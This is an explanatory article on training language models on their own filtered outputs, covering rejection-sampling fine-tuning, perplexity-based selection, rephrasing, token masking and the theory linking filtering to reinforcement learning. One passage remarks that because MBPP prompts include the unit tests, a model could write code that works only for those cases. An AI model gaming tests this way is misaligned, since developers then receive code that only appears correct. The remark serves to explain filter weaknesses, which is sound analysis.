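# Training language models on their own sampled outputs: methods, evidence and compute cost

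## What it means to train a model on its own outputs

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the work it should do, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. People usually write those solutions, but since about 2022 developers have also widely used solutions written by the model itself. They give the model the problems, have it answer each one many times, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune the same model on the rest.

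Answers sampled from the model in this way are self-output data, and the reference answers that come with a dataset are ground-truth data. Rephrased data lie between the two, because the model rewrites each reference answer in its own words. A candidate is one sampled answer before any filtering, and N is the number of candidates per question. The correctness filter selects the candidates to keep. It may run a program against unit tests (small automatic checks of what the program returns), compare a final number with the answer key, or use a model as a judge. Filters make mistakes, and filter precision is the share of kept candidates that are correct. Sampling candidates, filtering them and training on those kept is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and one cycle of these steps is a round. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term "rejection sampling"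 comes from statistics. A statistician who cannot draw directly from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and rejects the draws that fail a test.

The method took shape with *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which had a model write step-by-step reasoning for each question, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. It was inspired by expert iteration, a reinforcement learning technique in which an apprentice program imitates a slower expert and then takes the expert's place. STaR sampled one answer per question in each round. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sampled up to 100 per question in a single round and called this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) combined many samples with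 several rounds and called the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps in a similar way. All three methods discarded the wrong answers, whereas *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a second model that judges correctness. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) kept only the correct answer that was most predictable to the model, and focused mainly on how fine-tuning affects the model's other skills.

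### Next-token prediction, sampling and the training loss

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or symbols. Given a question x and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a complete answer y with L tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

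To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the probabilities become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Generating N different candidates requires some randomness, because greedy decoding would return the same answer N times.

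Supervised fine-tuning presents the model with a question and a finished answer and changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that the answer becomes more probable. The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gives probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to this sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and improbable tokens tend to influence that step most. Token masking leaves chosen tokens out of the sum, so they don't contribute to the step directly. The formula is the same whoever wrote the answer, so identical training code can fine-tune a model on human solutions or on its own.

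### Many right answers, some more predictable than others

Training uses the one answer in the dataset as the text to imitate, but most questions have many right answers. Wu and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the reciprocals of the roots of 5x² + 3x + 4. The reference solution calls the roots a and b, while a solution from Llama 3 8B Instruct calls them r₁ and r₂ and cites Vieta's formulas by name. Both divide the sum of the roots, −3/5, by their product, 4/5. In arithmetic word problems, even the order of the steps can vary. Yuan and colleagues counted solutions with reordered equations as different, since a model can hardly learn from a single solution that the order is free. Correct computer programs vary even more, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a test should run the program and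 ignore how closely its text resembles a reference.

Many different models can solve a task equally well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) isolate this with a toy task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. A dataset of reference labels sets one distribution over these answers, which may be far from the one the network already produces.

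Perplexity measures how far a text lies from what a model would expect. For an answer of L tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The sum is 7", an answer to "What is 3 + 4?", probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −0.92, −0.11 and −0.05, which average −0.44, so the perplexity is exp(0.44), or about 1.56. If a person had written "The tally is 7" instead, and the model gave "tally" a probability of 0.01 with the other three unchanged, the perplexity would be 3.9. Both answers are right, and the one unusual word accounts for the entire difference in perplexity. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty.

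Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an answer with low perplexity starts training with a low loss. The candidate with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest average log-probability. Chen and colleagues used this criterion in 2021 to pick one program out of many when no tests were available.

### Measuring what a model gains and loses

Since a model answers at random, it may solve a problem on some tries and fail on others. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The usual estimate, from the same 2021 paper, takes n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct:

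pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of five samples is correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@2 is 0.4. Researchers average the estimate over all problems. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@100 can solve many problems, but unreliably. A correctness filter collects its occasional successes.

Forgetting is the fall in a model's performance on other tasks after fine-tuning. Researchers train the model on one target task, such as programming, and then test it on non-target tasks, such as school mathematics or science questions. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the accuracy after training from the accuracy before, while Wu and colleagues report the change as a percentage of the original accuracy. A fall from 50% to 40% is a drop of 10 points by the first method and 20% by the second, so readers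 need to convert the figures before comparing them.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Its value depends on their order, because the average runs over P only. If P splits evenly between two answers and Q splits 90 to 10, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. Training methods differ in which direction they minimize. Supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing KL(source of the training answers‖model), called the forward direction. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model amounts to minimizing a divergence in the reverse direction, with the model first.

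In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model answers a question, a checker returns 1 or 0, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. This requires a way to check answers, but no worked solutions to imitate. The method is closely related to rejection sampling. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the basic formula multiplies each answer's contribution to the weight update by its reward, so wrong answers contribute nothing, just as if they had been filtered out. Common algorithms score each answer relative to the others for the same question, which makes the contribution of wrong answers negative and lowers their probability.

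Reinforcement learning samples new answers from the current model throughout training, so its data are called on-policy. Self-output data come from a copy of the model frozen at the start of the round, and they match the current model less closely as its weights change. The *Definitions* appendix of Lambert's RLHF Book notes that many writers on fine-tuning use "on-policy" more loosely, for any data from the same version of the model. Self-output data are on-policy by that definition.

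### What can a model learn from answers it could already give?

A model trained on its own outputs sees only answers it could already produce, which makes it hard to explain how the training could improve it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) connects this difficulty to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a signal cannot add information the signal lacked. In the simplest case, a model is fine-tuned on its own answers, sampled at temperature 1 and left unfiltered. The training answers then come from the model's own distribution, so the divergence that fine-tuning minimizes is zero before the first step. The average gradient is also zero, and the weights move only because of noise from the finite sample.

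Any gain must therefore come from some difference between the training answers and the model's ordinary output. The obvious difference is the correctness filter. If a model solves a problem on three tries in ten, the filter passes those three, and training shifts probability toward them from the other seven. The unit tests or answer key supply information the model did not have about which of its answers were right. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a paper on generating game code, treats the filter as what defines the next training distribution, and hence what the model learns. The filter cannot help on a problem where every candidate fails, because it leaves no answers to train on.

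Huang and colleagues suggest that a model could improve without an outside check because it may hold "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of compute to extract. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may be intractable in the worst case. Sampling many candidates and keeping those the model rates highly is a way to search for better answers, and fine-tuning stores the results in the weights. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) similarly describes its procedure as spending compute on sampling and checking during data construction, whereas other methods spend it each time the model is used. But where a model is confidently wrong, it will rate the wrong answer highly, and only an outside check can correct the error.

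Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, dropped the correctness filter. Their data differ from the model's usual outputs because they changed the sampling temperature and cut off improbable tokens. They distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value that follows "if n ==", one continuation is right, but many wrong ones keep a little probability. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several continuations may lead to a solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. No single temperature suits both, since a low one suppresses useful variety at forks and a high one allows errors at locks. They argue that fine-tuning can change the model's probabilities differently at locks and forks, and so bring out ability that the original settings concealed.

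Developers hope that training a model on its own outputs will improve its accuracy on the target task without requiring them to pay people for more solutions, which are expensive and scarce for difficult problems. They also hope that it will cause less forgetting. When a training answer uses wording the model wouldn't choose, such as "The tally is 7", much of the training goes toward making the model say "tally", which has nothing to do with arithmetic and may disturb other abilities that depend on the same weights. An answer in the model's own wording should require smaller changes. These two goals conflict to some degree, because an answer that the model already gives with near certainty has almost no loss, so training on it does little to correct the model's errors on the target task.

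## How self-output, rephrased and masked data are made

How predictable a training answer is to the model depends largely on how developers produce it. Wu and colleagues compared self-output data, rephrased data and reference answers with some tokens masked, all made from the same questions. For programming, they trained on 374 of the 974 Python problems in MBPP, a benchmark that includes unit tests. For mathematics, they used MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. Their two main models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B, could already follow instructions and solve many of the problems.

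### Self-output data

For each question, the model writes 32 candidates at a temperature of 0.7. The MATH prompt asks for the result on a last line that begins with "Answer:", so that a program can find it and compare it with the answer key. For MBPP, a program runs each candidate against the problem's unit tests. The model then scores the candidates that passed, and the one with the lowest perplexity goes into the training set. In pseudocode:

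```
training_set = []
for question, key in dataset:
    candidates = 32 answers sampled from model(question), temperature 0.7
    correct    = [y for y in candidates if check(y, key)]
    if correct is not empty:
        best = the y in correct with the lowest perplexity(model, question, y)
        add (question, best) to training_set
fine_tune(model, training_set)
```

Here "key" means the unit tests or the final answer. The loop never uses the worked solution that comes with the dataset. Scoring takes much less computation than sampling because one forward pass, a single run of the network, gives the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished candidate. Generating a candidate takes a separate pass for each token.

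The scoring step uses the standard perplexity from the previous section. The formula in Wu and colleagues' paper mistakenly omits the logarithm and puts the minus sign in front of the exponential, so it would give every text a value between −2.72 and −1. But the averages in the paper are all above 1, as the standard formula requires.

This example uses the problem from the previous section, which is to find the sum of the reciprocals of the roots of 5x² + 3x + 4. The answer is −3/4. Suppose the model writes five candidates instead of 32. The candidates and scores are invented.

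| Candidate | Reasoning | Final answer | Check | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the sum and product of the roots from Vieta's formulas and divides | −3/4 | pass | 1.22 |
| B | Finds both complex roots with the quadratic formula and adds their reciprocals | −3/4 | pass | 1.47 |
| C | Substitutes x = 1/y to get 4y² + 3y + 5 = 0, whose roots are the reciprocals, and reads off their sum | −3/4 | pass | 1.58 |
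| D | Same as A, with the wrong sign on the sum of the roots | 3/4 | fail | 1.17 |
| E | Same as A, with the wrong sign on both the sum and the product | −3/4 | pass | 1.31 |

The check removes D, and A has the lowest perplexity of the remaining four, so the model trains on A. The order of the steps matters. D reads almost exactly like A and happens to score better, so a procedure that picked the most predictable candidate before checking would have trained the model on a sign error. (The real pipeline never scores D, because it has already thrown it away.)

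E is more troublesome because its two errors cancel, so it passes a check that covers only the last line. With a slightly lower perplexity, E would have become the training answer. In their slides, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning is harder to check than the answer. Unit tests have a similar gap. The MBPP prompt includes the tests, so a model could in principle write code that works only for those few cases.

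Candidate C is arguably the neatest solution, but the rule discards it because it is the least expected. Selection by perplexity favors routine answers over elegant ones. It doesn't favor short answers, because perplexity averages over tokens. A 100-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. A 20-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.8 has a higher perplexity, 1.25, even though the model is about 400 times more likely to generate it. Predictable filler can therefore improve a candidate's score.

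The selected answers are very predictable. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, average perplexity on MBPP fell from 4.83 for the reference programs to 1.16 for self-output data, and on MATH from 2.45 to 1.34. The MBPP perplexities correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.21 and 0.86. The fall comes partly from sampling the model's own wording at a low temperature and partly from choosing the most predictable of the correct candidates.

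### Rephrased data

Rephrasing needs only one generation per question, because the model works with the reference answer in view. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method and tested it mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their prompt contains the question and the reference answer and asks the model to use the reference as a guide and write its own response. For mathematics the prompt ends with an invitation to think step by step. If y_ref is the reference answer, the two kinds of data come from different distributions:

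self-output: y sampled from p(y | x)

rephrased: y sampled from p(y | x, y_ref)

The training loss is −log p(y | x) in both cases. The developers remove the reference from the prompt before training, so the model learns to produce the rewritten answer from the question alone.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a word problem about three people who earn $60 washing cars. The reference solution has three short lines of arithmetic and the answer, 15. The model's version keeps the arithmetic but joins the steps with "so" and "therefore". It also opens with "Here is the response:", a needless phrase that goes into the training data too. In other examples the model adds much more. It expands a one-sentence answer that names three types of machine learning into a list with a paragraph on each, and it adds an explanation after a one-line function call.

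Rewriting can also introduce errors. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues compare the final answer in the rewritten text with the reference answer, and train on the original reference if the two differ. Wu and colleagues delete such cases, which left 327 of the 374 MBPP training problems. Neither check covers the reasoning, and open-ended questions have no final answer to compare. Yang and colleagues print a rewritten explanation of Python slicing that says `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second-to-last element. Rephrasing works on a much wider range of tasks than self-output, which needs a checkable answer, but many of those tasks have no check to catch such mistakes.

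Rephrased answers are less predictable than self-output data. Wu and colleagues measured their average perplexity at 1.69 on MBPP and 2.11 on MATH. On MATH, perplexity varied even more among rephrased answers than among the reference solutions. Wu and colleagues attribute this variation to hallucination (invented content). The difference between the two distributions above offers another explanation, because a step the model can easily write with the reference in view may be improbable without it.

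Yang and colleagues call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). A later MIT method has the same abbreviation. According to VentureBeat, the MIT method also relies on demonstrations and needs no reward function, but it aims for on-policy learning. Yang and colleagues instead rewrite the dataset once, before training starts.

### Token masking

Wu and colleagues proposed a third method, selective token masking, which generates no text. The model computes the perplexity of every token in each reference answer in one forward pass. A single token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. Training then excludes from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4.

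In the earlier example "The tally is 7", the four tokens have perplexities of 2, 100, 1.11 and 1.05, so only "tally" exceeds the threshold. Masking it reduces the total loss over the four tokens from about 5.45 to 0.85. The word stays in the text, so the model still uses "tally" as context when it predicts "is", but the loss doesn't directly train it to predict "tally".

A threshold of 2.5 masks roughly 20% to 24% of the tokens. Small changes to the threshold have little effect on this share, because few tokens lie near it. For Gemma 2 IT 2B on MBPP, a threshold of 2.5 masks 23.8% of tokens and a stricter one of 1.5 masks 26.1%. A threshold of 1,000 still masks 6.3%, so the model gave about one in sixteen tokens in the human-written programs a probability below 0.001.

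The mask removes improbable tokens whether they are odd word choices or steps the model hadn't learned. In the MATH solutions, it removes numbers and mathematical symbols as well as ordinary words, and some of these presumably carry content the solution was meant to teach. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of token with a variant that first fine-tunes a trial copy of the model on the full answers, then keeps only the tokens that became more predictable. This requires an extra training run, and it masked far more of the MATH data (39% of tokens for Gemma 2 IT 2B and 67% for Llama 3 8B Instruct). They also tried selecting tokens for the 2B model with a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. This worked less well than selecting them with the 2B model itself, probably because the larger model assigns high probability to some tokens that are improbable under the smaller one.

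### Choices that distinguish the methods

Wu and colleagues keep the most predictable correct answer to each question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also keeps one correct answer per question, so that the dataset stays the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning, but picks it at random. Yuan and colleagues wanted variety instead. They sampled 100 candidates per question at a temperature of 0.7 and dropped those with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation. They then grouped the rest by the list of equations each one used, kept one from each group and added these to the human-written solutions. In the example above they would keep A, B and C, and probably E, since its divisions are all correct and only its premises are wrong.

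This sorting leaves far fewer solutions than the number of correct candidates suggests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53 correct candidates per question, but only about five distinct ones. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct candidates and fewer than three distinct ones. Yuan and colleagues had first fine-tuned both models on the human solutions, and they think the larger one had largely memorized them. Keeping all distinct solutions also requires a rule for telling them apart. Solutions to word problems can be compared by their lists of equations, but programs and proofs need a different rule. Variety can also come from the prompt. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to solve each question by several named approaches, based on the work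 of the mathematician George Pólya, and finds that the variety helps later reinforcement learning only if the final answers are correct.

A developer can also help the model after it fails, which STaR (Zelikman et al.) calls rationalization. If the model answers a question wrongly, the developer shows it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. For example, when the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the developer adds it to the training set without the hint. Like rephrasing, rationalization gives the model information during sampling that it won't have later, but it needs only the final answer, whereas rephrasing needs a full solution.

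Reasoning may be poor if it was written to justify a known answer or reached the answer by luck. CommonsenseQA, the source of the grapes question, offers five choices, so a model that guesses is right one time in five. With 32 guesses per question, it would pass the check at least once on 99.9% of questions. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, rather than near zero, more often produced correct answers with bad reasoning and led to worse models. Yet Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7, as did Wu and colleagues. Their tasks may explain the difference, since a guess rarely produces the right number or a working program. Their models may also explain it, since they were more capable than the GPT-J model that Zelikman and colleagues used.

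A second model can score the reasoning itself. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. They added 1 if the final answer was correct and kept the candidates whose total exceeded a threshold. This filter might catch the cancelling errors in candidate E. It requires a second model and enough data to train it, and the quality of the filtered training set then depends on how accurately that model scores the steps.

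Without an answer key, a developer can sample many candidates and treat the most common final answer as correct. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this assumes correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, so a mistake the model makes every time is treated as correct. A developer can also skip filtering, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Most of these methods discard wrong candidates, but *SkillFactory* (2025) uses them. The model writes a short assessment of each candidate, and software joins wrong and right candidates, with the assessments between them, into one long answer that ends with a correct solution. The method needs both kinds of candidate because it is meant to teach the model to check its work and try again.

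| Choice | Example | What it requires | If the model cannot solve the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most predictable correct answer | Wu and colleagues | Unit tests or a final answer | Drops it |
| Keep all distinct correct answers | Yuan and colleagues | A final answer and a rule for telling solutions apart | Keeps the human solution |
| Show the answer after a failure | Zelikman and colleagues | A final answer that can serve as a hint | Tries again with the hint, then drops it |
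| Rephrase the reference | Yang and colleagues | A full reference solution | Rewrites the reference, or keeps it unchanged if the check fails |
| Mask improbable tokens | Wu and colleagues | A full reference solution | Keeps it, without the improbable tokens |
| Score each step with a second model | Zeng and colleagues | A final answer and a trained scoring model | Drops it, unless a wrong answer scores above the threshold |
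| Take a majority vote | *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* | Questions only | May train on a wrong answer |
| Join wrong and right attempts | *SkillFactory* | A final answer and candidates of both kinds | Drops it |
| Use no filter | Zhang and colleagues | Questions only | Trains on wrong answers |

### Questions the model never solves

The last column of the table matters because a model has most to learn from the questions it never solves. When Wu and colleagues made self-output data from MBPP with Llama 3 8B Instruct, only 213 of the 374 training problems (57%) remained. That is surprisingly few, because the same model solved 59% of the test problems in a single attempt and should have solved well over 60% of the training problems in 32 attempts. Some of the 161 missing problems were probably dropped for a reason other than the model failing to solve them. Either way, a model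 trained on self-output data practices on fewer problems than one trained on the references, and mostly on the easier ones.

Masking keeps all 374 problems. But when the model can't solve a problem, it likely assigns low probability to the steps it lacks, and the mask excludes low-probability tokens from the loss. Those steps remain in the context, but the model trains only on the predictable parts of the solution. Rephrasing preserves the steps better because the model can copy them from the reference into its own version.

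The share of failed questions that rationalization recovers depends on the task. On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues' model answered 78.2% of the training questions correctly without hints, and hints added another 8.5%. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5%, and more than 70% of the questions remained unused. A plausible reason is that a model can easily write a sentence justifying "grocery cart" when given that answer, but being told that the answer to a math problem is 15 gives it little information about the calculation.

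Developers can also combine the methods so that each question gets the most natural answer available. *Mind the Gap* first looks for a correct answer among the model's own samples. If there is none, it shows the model the reference solution, prompts it to restate the solution in its own words, and checks several of these restatements. If none is correct, it uses the reference itself. The resulting dataset covers every question, but the hardest questions have the least predictable answers. The combined method also requires both a checkable answer and a full solution for each question.

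When there is no solution to copy or rephrase, the model can practice on easier problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies this to formal mathematics. For each problem that the system hasn't yet solved, one model writes a related but simpler problem, and another attempts both. The answers are proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The approach depends on this, because the newly written problems have no answer key.

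## What theory says filtering and retraining do to a model

The effect of a correctness filter on a model's answers to a single question can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model has only three ways to answer the problem about the roots of 5x² + 3x + 4. It uses Vieta's formulas correctly 15% of the time, uses the quadratic formula correctly 10% of the time, and makes a sign error the other 75%. Its success rate, p, is 0.25. A perfect filter removes the sign errors, so 60% of the kept answers use Vieta's formulas and 40% use the quadratic formula. Each method is four times as common as before, and the ratio between them is unchanged.

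This works for any number of possible answers. If m₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, the kept answers follow the distribution

q(y) = m₀(y) / p if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

This is the model's own distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. If the filter passes some wrong answers, the distribution is instead conditioned on the answer passing the filter. Sampling settings such as temperature also affect m₀.

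A developer with a reliable checker could draw from q without training, by sampling until an answer passes. This takes four tries on average in this example. Fine-tuning moves that computation into training, as Dai and Du explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026).

### The closest distribution that is always correct

Many distributions give only correct answers. The model could always use Vieta's formulas, for example, or split evenly between the two methods. Of all these distributions, q has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, with the new distribution first and the original second. Shenfeld and colleagues give a short proof. Let d be any distribution that is always correct. For a correct answer, m₀(y) = p · q(y), so

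KL(d‖m₀) = Σ d(y) log( d(y) / (p · q(y)) ) = KL(d‖q) − log p

The last term is the same for every d, and KL(d‖q) is zero only when d equals q, so the minimum is −log p. For p = 0.25, this is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Splitting evenly between the two correct methods would give 1.41 nats, and always using Vieta's formulas would give 1.90. The minimum grows as questions get harder, reaching 4.6 nats at p = 0.01.

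The order of the two distributions matters. In KL(m₀‖q), the sign error contributes 0.75 · log(0.75/0), which is infinite. The same term is infinite for every other always-correct distribution, so KL in this order cannot rank them. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless put the original model first when they define the ideal labels for their handwritten-digit task. Their definition works only if the sum covers just the correct labels, and it then gives q again. They also put the original model first when they relate divergence to forgetting in experiments, but there the value is finite because a trained network doesn't give any answer a probability of exactly zero.

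### Filtered training and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning raises the success rate directly. Let m be the current model and P its success rate, which is the sum of m(y) over the correct answers. The gradient of m(y) equals m(y) times the gradient of log m(y), so

∇P = Σ m(y) ∇log m(y), summed over correct y

This is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fine-tuning on filtered answers instead follows

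Σ q(y) ∇log m(y) = (1/p) Σ m₀(y) ∇log m(y), summed over correct y

Before the first step, m equals m₀, and the two sums are identical. The factor 1/p changes the size of the step on this question but not its direction. The factor disappears if the developer keeps every correct answer and divides the total by the number of candidates.

After that step the sums differ, because the policy gradient needs answers from the current model, while the stored answers came from m₀. Consider the simplest possible model, with one adjustable score for each of the three answers. At the start, both methods change the scores for Vieta, quadratic formula and sign error in the proportions +0.45, +0.30 and −0.75. Now suppose the model has moved to probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10%. Training on the stored answers then changes the scores by −0.05, +0.15 and −0.10, lowering the Vieta score because 65% is above the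 target of 60%. The policy gradient, scaled in the same way, gives +0.07, +0.03 and −0.10, raising the scores of both correct answers because it has no such target.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes work by Qin and Springenberg that treats fine-tuning as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound comes from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u = m(y)/m₀(y):

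P ≥ p + Σ m₀(y) log( m(y) / m₀(y) ), summed over correct y

Training on filtered answers raises the right-hand side of the inequality. As *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out, the inequality is exact only at u = 1, that is, where the model hasn't changed. In the example, a model that has fully learned q is always right, but the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.60. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each stored answer's contribution by u, within limits. This weighting cannot add correct answers that the original model never produced.

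A fixed target also has advantages. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training only on stored correct answers is stable, whereas lowering the probability of stored wrong answers can make a model fail catastrophically. A fixed target also preserves variety. By contrast, if the three-score model took many small policy-gradient steps, sampling new answers at each step, it would reach 99% accuracy but use Vieta's formulas 87% of the time and the quadratic formula 12%. The more common method gets more reward, which makes it more common still.

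Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute this loss of variety to the direction of the divergence. KL(q‖m), which fine-tuning minimizes, is large if the model gives very little probability to even one correct answer that q contains. With m first, as in reinforcement learning with a penalty, the divergence can be small even when the model leaves out some correct answers, as long as it avoids wrong ones. The penalized target itself keeps Vieta and the quadratic formula at 60 to 40 and approaches q as the penalty shrinks, so the loss of variety comes from how the algorithm moves toward the target.

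Shenfeld and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they prove that policy gradients converge to the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. But their proof requires each step to fit the current filtered distribution almost completely, and the errors across all steps to have a finite sum. An ordinary policy-gradient step changes the model only slightly before new samples are drawn. They also acknowledge that the distributions a neural network can represent don't generally have the geometry the proof needs.

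### Rounds as expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization is a way to raise a probability that is too hard to maximize directly. Singh and colleagues apply it to the probability that the model's answer is correct, which in principle requires a sum over every possible text. The identity from the proof above, with the current model m in place of m₀, can be rearranged as

log P = KL(d‖m conditioned on being correct) − KL(d‖m)

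This holds for any always-correct distribution d. Since the first term cannot be negative, −KL(d‖m) is a lower bound on log P. The expectation step samples and filters, which sets d to the model's current distribution conditioned on being correct. This makes the first term zero and the bound exact. The maximization step holds d fixed and fine-tunes the model on it, which reduces KL(d‖m) and raises the bound. After both steps, log P cannot be lower than before. With many questions, the same argument applies to the average of log P if each question counts equally.

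The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and a new model that fits d at least as well as the old one. The second assumption may not hold in ReST-EM, because Singh and colleagues restart from the base model in every round. They do this to limit drift, and it preserved performance on other tasks better. Zeng and colleagues prefer to continue from the latest model, and they point out that with very short rounds the procedure becomes online reinforcement learning.

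Taken literally, the theory implies that one round is enough. A model that fitted q perfectly would always correctly answer every question it had solved before, and later rounds would change nothing. In practice, further rounds can help because training fits q only partly, and because training on solved questions may also improve the model's answers to unsolved ones. Expectation-maximization accounts for only the first of these reasons.

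### How many answers to keep per question

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent try, all N candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the question enters the training set is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, is the same as pass@k with k = N. If each candidate is correct with probability p, 32 candidates give 81% coverage at p = 0.05 but only 28% at p = 0.01, so many hard questions drop out of the data even when the model can solve them. Reaching 95% coverage would take about 300 candidates at p = 0.01 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001.

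The remaining questions differ in how many correct answers they supply. With 32 candidates, a question with p = 0.8 yields about 26 correct answers and one with p = 0.05 yields 1.6, a ratio of 16 to 1. Limiting how many answers are kept per question shifts training toward difficult questions. The ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1 if the developer keeps at most four, and to about 1.2 to 1 if the developer keeps one, as Wu and colleagues do.

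Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what each rule maximizes when the model draws new answers at every step. Keeping all correct answers maximizes the average success rate. Giving each solved question equal total weight maximizes something close to the average logarithm of the success rate. The average step for a question is then

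( 1 − (1 − p)^N ) ∇log p = ( (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p ) ∇p

In *ANCORA* (2026), coverage appears explicitly as the factor in front of ∇log p, which is the chance of at least one success. The fraction in front of ∇p is the weight the rule gives to a small gain in the success rate. On the same scale, keeping all answers gives every question a weight of 1.

| Success rate p | Coverage with N = 32 | Average number correct | Weight with equal totals per question |
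|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 16 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 8 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 81% | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 28% | 0.32 | 27.5 |
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.03 | 31.5 |

The weight rises as questions get harder, but it can't exceed N. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this limit by writing the gradient of log p as an infinite sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A method with N samples follows only the first N terms. Sampling more candidates therefore changes what the training maximizes, as well as making the estimate less noisy. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that divides rewards by their standard deviation, falls between the two rules, with a weight of about 4.6 at p = 0.05.

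Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better goal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that it is, because ordinary supervised training also maximizes a log-probability. Davis and Recht reply in effect that this analogy holds only when a question has a single correct answer, and they see no reason to prefer any rule to the plain average. They add that a sufficiently flexible model would eventually always answer correctly under any of these rules. The choice matters when a model cannot learn to answer every question correctly or when training stops early, and both are normal in practice.

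### Keeping the most predictable answer

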